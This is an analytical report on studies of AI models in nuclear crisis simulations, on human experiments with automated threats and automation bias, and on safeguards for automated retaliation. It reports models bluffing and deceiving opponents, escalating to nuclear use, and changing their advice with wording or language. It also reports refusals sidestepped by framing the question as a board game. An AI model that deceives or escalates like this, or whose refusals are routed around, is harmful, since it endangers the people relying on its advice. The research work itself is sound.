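A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. A military staff could ask one to interpret an opponent's behaviour or compare possible responses. Much of the research on how such models handle a crisis follows a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which models played invented countries. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and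 that some used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the models also got into arms races.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed crisis simulation so far. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

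| Scenario | Maximum turns | What the prompt told the models |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | 40 | Allies will defect if you look weak |
| Power transition (two versions) | 40 | A rising state is challenging a declining one |
| Resource race | 15 | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins everything |
| First-strike fear | 15 | The enemy is preparing to launch, and whoever strikes first will probably survive |
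| Regime survival | 20 | Defeat will destroy your government |
| Standoff | 12 | Delay strengthens your opponent |

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal announcing what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's current choice. After each turn they saw what the other had signalled and done, and Payne gave them a record of recent turns and of earlier major deceptions, so they could learn from each other's bluffs.

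The models chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne had given it. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher score usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a lead of five points won the game.

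Each action at 125 or above also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### What the models chose

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Games with an action scored 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
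| Games with an action scored 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The win totals exclude the games that models played against themselves. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side took an action scored 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because the actions scored 850 and 950 are threats and preparations. A game in which a model threatened cities without firing anything would also count.

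No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their actions. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give way. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes a similar view from Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 wargame: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

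Three actions reached strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in another. The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in the simulation could only make an action more severe, and that Payne nevertheless counts GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out war. This is a fair objection to the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 had chosen such extreme actions before the accidents.

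### How opponents exploited restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, despite having nuclear superiority. It usually signalled restraint and followed through, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Payne found that opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" about half the time, but this meant they believed it would hold back.

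GPT-5.2's threats did not help it, and it often failed to act on them. Across the tournament, it made 241 explicit conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34. In one alliance game, it warned that it would respond if Claude used nuclear weapons. In the same turn, Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. In its private reasoning, Claude treated this weak response as an opportunity to break GPT-5.2's resolve.

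Payne suspects the restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If raters prefer peaceful answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation even when it is losing. He says he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods.

GPT-5.2 took an action scored 450 or higher in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. It won six of its eight games against other models. In one standoff, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

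In a regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose multiple nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into strategic nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation. It may have behaved differently only because defeat was near, but its earlier restraint misled Gemini either way.

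A retaliation system that behaved like this would fail both conditions for robustness. An adversary could gain by threatening it when there was plenty of time, but might then trigger retaliation by threatening it again near a deadline. Its behavior in earlier crises would make the adversary more confident and give no warning of the change.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the simulation doesn't prove that deadlines alone caused the change. In two of those scenarios, the models were also told that their state's survival was at stake, and in the resource race, the loser lost everything. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

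Claude gained an advantage by making its signals reliable only when little was at stake. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when escalation was low, but went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. Its opponents had a record of recent mismatches but failed to adapt. An adversary could use the same method to deceive an automated assessor that judged credibility by an overall average, because many honest minor signals would outweigh a few important lies.

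### What followed a nuclear threat

Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions scored 450 or higher, the main text gives a rate of 18 per cent, but an appendix table gives 4 out of 28, or 14 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27 per cent.

Only 28 actions scored 450 or higher, so the true rate at which opponents de-escalated after them could plausibly be between 4 and 33 per cent. It is therefore uncertain whether more extreme nuclear actions were less effective than milder ones. Judging whether nuclear threats helped also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions. A rate of 10 per cent would mean the threats helped, while 40 per cent would mean they made matters worse.

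The results are a better test of coercion than of deterrence. They show how opponents responded once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, when both sides were already competing for territory. The count would not include threats that prevented a challenge from starting. The simulation therefore supports the view that nuclear threats are poor at making an opponent back down, but it provides little evidence on whether a known retaliation system would prevent an attack.

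Accidents made matters worse because opponents took them as evidence of aggressive intentions. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Telling the truth might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated on purpose could make the same excuse. States have the same difficulty after a false alarm or a stray missile, and need evidence to support their explanation.

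### Did the game cause the escalation?

The scoring rule gave the models a strong reason to escalate. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost four points behind when it threatened its opponent's cities. The opponent made a lesser nuclear threat at the same time and lost the game. The threat's higher score gained territory whether or not the opponent believed it. A concession would usually have lost territory under the same rule, which may help explain why no model made one.

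The rule alone can't explain the models' behavior, since they acted differently under it. In 40 turns of the alliance scenario, when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, Red was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

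This suggests that the goal matters more than the supply of weapons, but there were only a few runs of each version. The players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the experiment differs from Payne's in more than one way. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and changing the source of the goals and the form of the moves separately.

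*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers an explanation based on training. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, including Schelling and Kahn, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on opponents believing them. Private discussions, where officials may express more doubt, rarely become training data.

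Some evidence suggests that language models repeat patterns from their training text. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Training text and instructions could both explain escalation. A model may have learned from strategic texts how to escalate, and do so when it is instructed to win. If so, removing aggressive goals from its instructions would be an easier first step than retraining it, but an owner who wants to deter an adversary can't leave out every goal.

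### How wording and language change the answer

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models with a much simpler task. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

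Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of these responses. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the two options together made up 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. All five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

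The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. A military user could turn the randomness down, but the model would then just repeat one answer, which might be a bad one. If the randomness remains, a person who wants support for a threat can keep asking. For example, if a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of independent runs, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

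The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

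The language in which a model reasons can change its answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state by choosing the last move in a ten-round game. The state's opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt said that the leaders expected to win. When the state was already far ahead and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

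In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English more than doubled the original launch rate of 40 per cent, though the instruction contained no information about the conflict. Each figure comes from 30 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

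Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them more strongly with human suffering. That may be part of the reason, but French had the same effect on Claude Sonnet in this scenario, and five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse when someone describes the same decision differently.

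GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes the effect of the setting easy to see.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | An action scored 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | An action scored 450 or higher in 100% of games |
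| Touchent | One final move against a rival that cannot retaliate | A nuclear launch in 100% of English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice on behalf of a real nuclear-armed state | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of responses |

The rows measure different things, but they show that GPT-5.2 is not simply peaceful or aggressive. A government that tested it in only one of these settings could badly misjudge how it would behave in another.

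### From a game to a deployed system

Nobody has shown that a state would connect a language model directly to nuclear weapons. A system like Perimeter follows a fixed procedure that a persuasive message cannot change. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and bargaining, and will not decide whether to launch. Advising leaders seems the more likely use, but the quality of the advice still matters because a president may have only minutes to question it.

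Role-playing can also push a model towards dramatic behaviour that would be inappropriate in a military adviser. Payne's prompts described Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini repeatedly described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its characteristic behaviour. The descriptions are therefore less likely to explain the differences between models, but they could still have made all the models more aggressive.

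Jensen and colleagues recommend separately testing the complete deployed system, including its instructions, documents and links to other software, because it may behave differently from the model alone. Their scenarios leave out options that advisers would normally consider, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

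The tests are most useful as evidence of what an adversary could manipulate. A language model that helps assess a crisis has to read material the adversary can influence, such as speeches, news reports and intercepted messages. If a few sentences or a change of language can alter the model's advice, an adversary could choose words for their effect on the model as well as on its owner. Nobody has yet tested this against a real military system, but it is the same kind of weakness that lets a carefully placed reflector mislead a classifier.

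Arden would make Brack's task easier by using a commercial model that Brack could also buy. League and Dawson point out that knowing which models a rival uses could help a state predict that rival's decisions. Brack could privately simulate the same crisis thousands of times to find threats that lead to a concession, without the danger of probing Arden's real defences. Arden could protect itself by changing the model or keeping its instructions secret, though it would have to repeat its own tests after every change.

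## Experiments with people: do automated threats persuade, and do operators resist false warnings?

No government has had to respond to an openly declared automated nuclear threat, so there is no historical evidence on whether leaders would give in to one. Researchers have instead put this question to British voters and politicians. They have also run wargames in which players could automate their own forces, and experiments on how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice.

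### The same threat, with and without a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive when a computer will carry it out. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

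In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would have the final say, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said how strongly they supported or opposed crossing the line.

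The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control. The percentages for Members of Parliament (MPs) come from an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

| | 2023 public survey | 2024 public survey | Survey of MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
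| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's obligation to Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

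The 2024 survey left out the sentences about who would have the final say, because a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Perhaps an automated threat is less frightening when people can imagine someone overriding it, but the two surveys' results could also differ by chance.

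Putin's wording also mattered. Respondents in the 2023 survey first read a vaguer warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons, and 35 per cent then thought Russia would probably use one if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, with or without automation, the figure was 56 per cent. Among MPs, making the threat explicit increased reluctance to cross the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. An aggressor could therefore get most of the effect on MPs without building an automated system.

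Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to provoke a backlash, leading more people to see Russia as a danger and support higher military spending. They found no significant increase in either compared with an explicit threat that left Putin in control. Respondents already saw Russia as very threatening, so there was little room for an increase. An aggressor already set on making an explicit nuclear threat may therefore provoke little extra political backlash by automating it, at least at first.

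In all three surveys, the aggressor has the machine. Russia uses it to protect territory it has just seized, as Brack did with the strait. The results don't show whether such a machine would protect its owner from threats, which Arden would want to know before building one. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also strengthen defensive threats, but they leave that to future research.

### Why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more believable

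The MPs were more reluctant to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can reason with a computer. With catastrophe possible, they may have preferred the safer choice. This explanation requires MPs to dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones. Someone who only weighs outcomes by their probability would treat a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use the same as an even chance that the true figure is 9 or 69 per cent, because those two figures average 39. Many people do prefer known odds, so the explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask MPs how confident they were in their estimates.

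The other explanation is political. An MP might find it easier to convince voters that backing down was justified by an unprecedented machine than by an ordinary threat from Putin. If so, an aggressor gains leverage from automation because it gives the other side an excuse to back down, even if it doesn't make nuclear war seem more likely.

The result itself is also uncertain. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if automation had no effect. But they compared the two threats on three questions, and a strict correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. Each MP also read both versions, in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but draws attention to the one detail that changed.

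In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for policy readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the findings as showing that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the 2023 survey clearly showed both effects. The 2024 survey clearly showed only the effect on credibility, and the results for MPs clearly showed only the effect on willingness to back down.

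### Backing down from a machine that might fire anyway

A machine that makes mistakes may launch even if NATO backs down. A government should therefore weigh how much crossing the line adds to the danger. This is the same difference between R and F that determined whether retaliation on uncertain evidence could deter an attack.

In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not. Crossing the line therefore added no more perceived danger under automation than under Putin's control. Among MPs, it added about 11 points under automation and 12 under Putin's control. On these averages, someone who cared only about avoiding nuclear war had no more reason to back down under automation than under Putin's control.

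This comparison is rough, because averages can hide large differences seen by some respondents, and respondents may have imagined different periods when they estimated the chance of a mistake. It still raises a problem for an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage the target to back down. That is reasonable if the target expects the aggressor to switch the machine off after getting what it wants. But if Brack keeps its machine running after Arden gives up the strait, Arden still faces much the same risk of an accident.

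### What respondents knew that leaders might not

In every version, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, intelligence had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government would rarely have such clear evidence, because it is hard to prove what software controls or whether its owner has kept an override.

Doubt about whether the machine is real could reduce the credibility it adds to the threat. Suppose people who doubt the machine treat the threat as an ordinary one from Putin. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is real, the 12.3-point increase in credibility would fall to about 6 points, and at 20 per cent it would fall to about 2.5. The effect could even become negative if people took a doubtful claim about automation as a sign that Putin was bluffing about everything.

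Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect and say that future studies should test this. They also argue that a claim of automation needs only some chance of being true to work, because people may worry that a leader has taken such a reckless step. The effect could depend on the audience. Even a small chance that the machine exists might frighten a voter, while a defence minister who has seen many Russian bluffs might dismiss the claim.

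Researchers could give groups of experienced officials different evidence about an automated retaliation system to see how much evidence of automation they need before they change their plans. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 with a similar design. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI.

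### Teams that chose to automate

The British surveys measured how people respond to another country's automated system. The International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people played in 115 games, shows why a government might want such a system itself. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

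The organisers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a cyberattack that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had such an attack against them, and told the remaining teams both things or neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
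| We can attack their NC3 | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can attack the other's NC3 | 38% | 11% |
| They can attack our NC3 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

In this game, teams became more cautious when their own NC3 was vulnerable and they couldn't attack the neighbour's. Many strategists had feared that a country in this position would launch early, before it lost the ability to launch. The teams that used nuclear weapons were those that could attack the neighbour's NC3. The organisers had given the same warnings about uncertainty for both cyberattacks, but players trusted their own attack more than they feared the neighbour's. Teams used nuclear weapons in only about ten games, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

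More worryingly, many teams responded to vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automating nuclear use. One team authorised commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. Another planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, would retaliate automatically if it suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

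These choices could help discourage an attack on NC3. Brack has less reason to disable Arden's communications to prevent retaliation if Arden's commanders or machines can launch without them. But if Arden's rule is to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, it could launch after misidentifying the attacker or mistaking an ordinary network failure for an attack.

The game cannot show whether announcing such a rule would have worked, because no opposing team responded to the players' plans. It does show that people will consider automation when they think their NC3 is vulnerable, even if nobody suggests it as a way to win a dispute. An adversary could therefore push a state towards a more dangerous system by convincing it that someone has penetrated its networks.

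RAND studied automation in conventional war in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players in its wargame gave their weapons more or less autonomy to show resolve, much as a state might raise its alert level. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

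That is a serious weakness if both sides use autonomy as a signal. Suppose Arden gives its patrol drones permission to fire to look determined, and Brack does the same. Each side's people may understand this as a warning, but the drones will act on whatever they detect, so they could now fire on a ship that strays off course.

RAND suggested that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones. This seems to conflict with the British surveys, but the two results concern different sources of credibility. A crewed ship puts its owner's sailors at risk, so an attack on it may force the owner to respond. An automated launch system is frightening because its owner may be unable to stop it. Removing people from a patrol could weaken the first kind of credibility without creating the second. RAND's findings come from an exploratory wargame, so they are better evidence that these problems can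 occur than of how often they would.

### How readily people follow a machine

A person who checks a machine's warnings is useful only if they will sometimes overrule it. Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a real danger because the machine gave no alarm. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

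Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst. After that, they could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. In some control rounds, they received no advice.

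People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. Those with a moderate background did so in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators trust it more without helping them spot errors.

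Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice question wrong changed their answers in over 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This fits the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when Petrov doubted the computer partly because he knew the satellite system's faults.

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

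| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary tables show higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public group barely did. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education can help people judge when to trust AI.

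Training is only one possible reason for the difference. Cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, while the public group answered 52 per cent correctly, close to what guessing between two options would produce. The public group therefore had more reason to accept advice than the cadets did. The cadets were also volunteers who received a little course credit, and they took part three years after the public group, when AI was more familiar.

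A low rate of changed answers does not by itself show good judgement, because people may have kept wrong answers by rejecting correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian.

An adversary could also exploit the cadets' attention to testing. In the experiment, an adviser described as having "extensive testing" was wrong as often as one described as still in training, so the description didn't help cadets judge whether the advice was right. Outside the experiment, a good test record is usually a reason for trust. But if an adversary finds a way to deceive a system that has passed all its tests, operators will be more inclined to believe the false result. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias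 errors when a machine had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Nuclear warning staff may learn to distrust even a real alarm, as Defense Secretary Brown feared in 1980. An adversary can encourage that distrust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which drew on interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise, describes a "liar's dividend" for attackers who corrupt the data that an AI system uses. Once operators know that some data may be false, they may hesitate over data that is true. Corrupted data could therefore cause paralysis as well as mistaken escalation.

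Neither aircraft experiment tested missile warning, and the participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Officers on duty would have more training and several minutes to decide instead of seconds, but they would also be far more afraid. They would usually have colleagues and other sensors to consult, which should help them catch a machine's error unless everyone is looking at the same false data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that skill and experience change how people use a machine's advice, but they do not show how likely a warning officer would be to accept a false alarm.

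### From volunteers to leaders

Surveys and games are most reliable when they compare similar groups under different conditions. If only automation varies between two randomly chosen groups, it probably explains any difference in their answers. The size of the effect in a real crisis is much harder to predict. An MP who supports defending Estonia in a questionnaire might change position after an hour of intelligence briefings, or after learning that an ally had withdrawn.

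Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's answers are useful. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which the public and elites responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. They also cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. But other studies have found large differences between elites and the public on nuclear weapons, and the British MPs did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more credible. The public surveys are probably better evidence of the political pressure leaders would face in a nuclear crisis than of what those leaders would believe.

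A prime minister and a few advisers, not MPs, would make the final decision, in consultation with allies. A group can decide differently than its members would alone. In the International Crisis Wargame, one player acting as head of government wanted to use nuclear weapons, but the rest of the team refused and removed the player from office.

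## Safeguards and state policies: what has been proposed and adopted

Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame automated nuclear use because they feared an attack on their own command system. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, recommended similar automation for the United States. Most other proposals try instead to give people more time or better evidence. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their promises differ in how much else they cover.

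### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, were shortening the time between detection and impact, and that a President might soon be unable to decide on a response before the warheads landed. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose a response from decisions made in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. An attacker would then have less to gain by trying to strike before the President could decide.

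The worry is reasonable, but a machine saves only the time people spend deciding. In Blair's timeline, American land-based missiles leave their silos five to ten minutes after the President's order. If an attack took ten minutes from launch to impact, the machine would have at most five minutes to detect and assess it, and perhaps none. It would probably have to fire before a second kind of sensor could confirm the attack. Stealthy missiles make this worse because a machine cannot respond to missiles its sensors have not detected.

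Shanahan publicly rejected the idea the following month, although he ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department. Another objection is that the United States has submarines at sea, so it does not have to launch within minutes. Supporters can answer that submarines are no use if nobody is left to give them an order. That is a good argument for having several commanders in different places who can give the order, and perhaps for a machine like Perimeter that waits for nuclear explosions, but not for a machine that launches on a warning.

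An American dead hand (an automated retaliation system) would discourage a surprise attack on the leadership. It would not help against a threat to sink patrol ships, and it would make a faked attack far more dangerous.

### What each safeguard blocks

The table sets the main safeguards against the three routes to leverage, again with Arden as the owner and Brack as the adversary.

| Safeguard | Threats against the owner | Ambiguous or false signals | Doubt about the trigger | New weakness |
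|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-strike force that can wait | Arden need not fear losing its deterrent, but its cities are still exposed | A false alarm no longer forces a quick choice | Little effect | Radio links and surviving commanders become targets |
| Confirmation by physically different sensors | No effect | Brack must deceive both kinds | No effect | Blinding one sensor can hide an attack |
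| Delay | Little effect | Many false alarms clear up in time | No effect | Brack can plan to strike within the delay |
| Human authority to launch or stop | Gives Brack somebody to threaten | A person can use context the machine lacks | Brack cannot learn a fixed rule, but may bet on hesitation | Brack can kill, isolate or mislead that person |
| Graded responses | Easier to refuse small demands | Mistakes cost less | Small attacks get an answer | Arden may use the weaker responses too readily |
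| Limits on when automation is on | The switch itself becomes something to bargain over | No risk of automatic launch while it is off | Brack must also guess whether it is on | Crises, when Arden would switch it on, are the most dangerous time |
| Hotline | Also carries threats | An accused state can explain | Arden can clarify its limits | Brack can lie |
| Launch notification | No effect | Separates announced tests from unexplained launches | No effect | A strike could hide behind an announced test |
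| Agreed ban on automated launch | Brack can no longer invoke the machine's danger | Warning staff can still be fooled | Removes the machine's trigger, if Arden complies | A rival may cheat unseen |

A second-strike force is the most effective safeguard because it removes Arden's reason to hurry, so Brack gains much less by faking an alarm. Brack might instead try to undermine Arden's confidence in that force by hinting that its AI can find the submarines. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. A false belief that the submarines can be tracked could do similar harm.

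Delay works on the same principle. In Barrett and colleagues' model, if alarms take two minutes on average to resolve, waiting four more minutes resolves about 86 per cent of those still open. But a delay is safe only if the forces and commanders can survive an attack during it. If Brack knows that Arden's machine will do nothing for four minutes, Brack will try to destroy Arden's communications in the first three.

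One safeguard can also make up for another's weakness. Requiring different sensors to agree makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide, as the three-sensor example showed. The risk of a hidden attack matters much less to a state with secure submarines. If Arden has them and was going to wait anyway, Brack gains little by hiding an attack for ten minutes. But a state that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit can't afford to wait, so each added check increases the risk that it will lose its deterrent.

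Arden could automate only steps that it can reverse, such as moving leaders to shelters, dispersing aircraft or disconnecting a network. A false alarm would then waste some fuel and perhaps cause some embarrassment. But Brack can trigger false alarms repeatedly, and in a crisis it might mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack. Automating limited uses of force is harder to justify, because Baliga and colleagues found that a weaker weapon can tempt a defender to retaliate when it is unsure who attacked.

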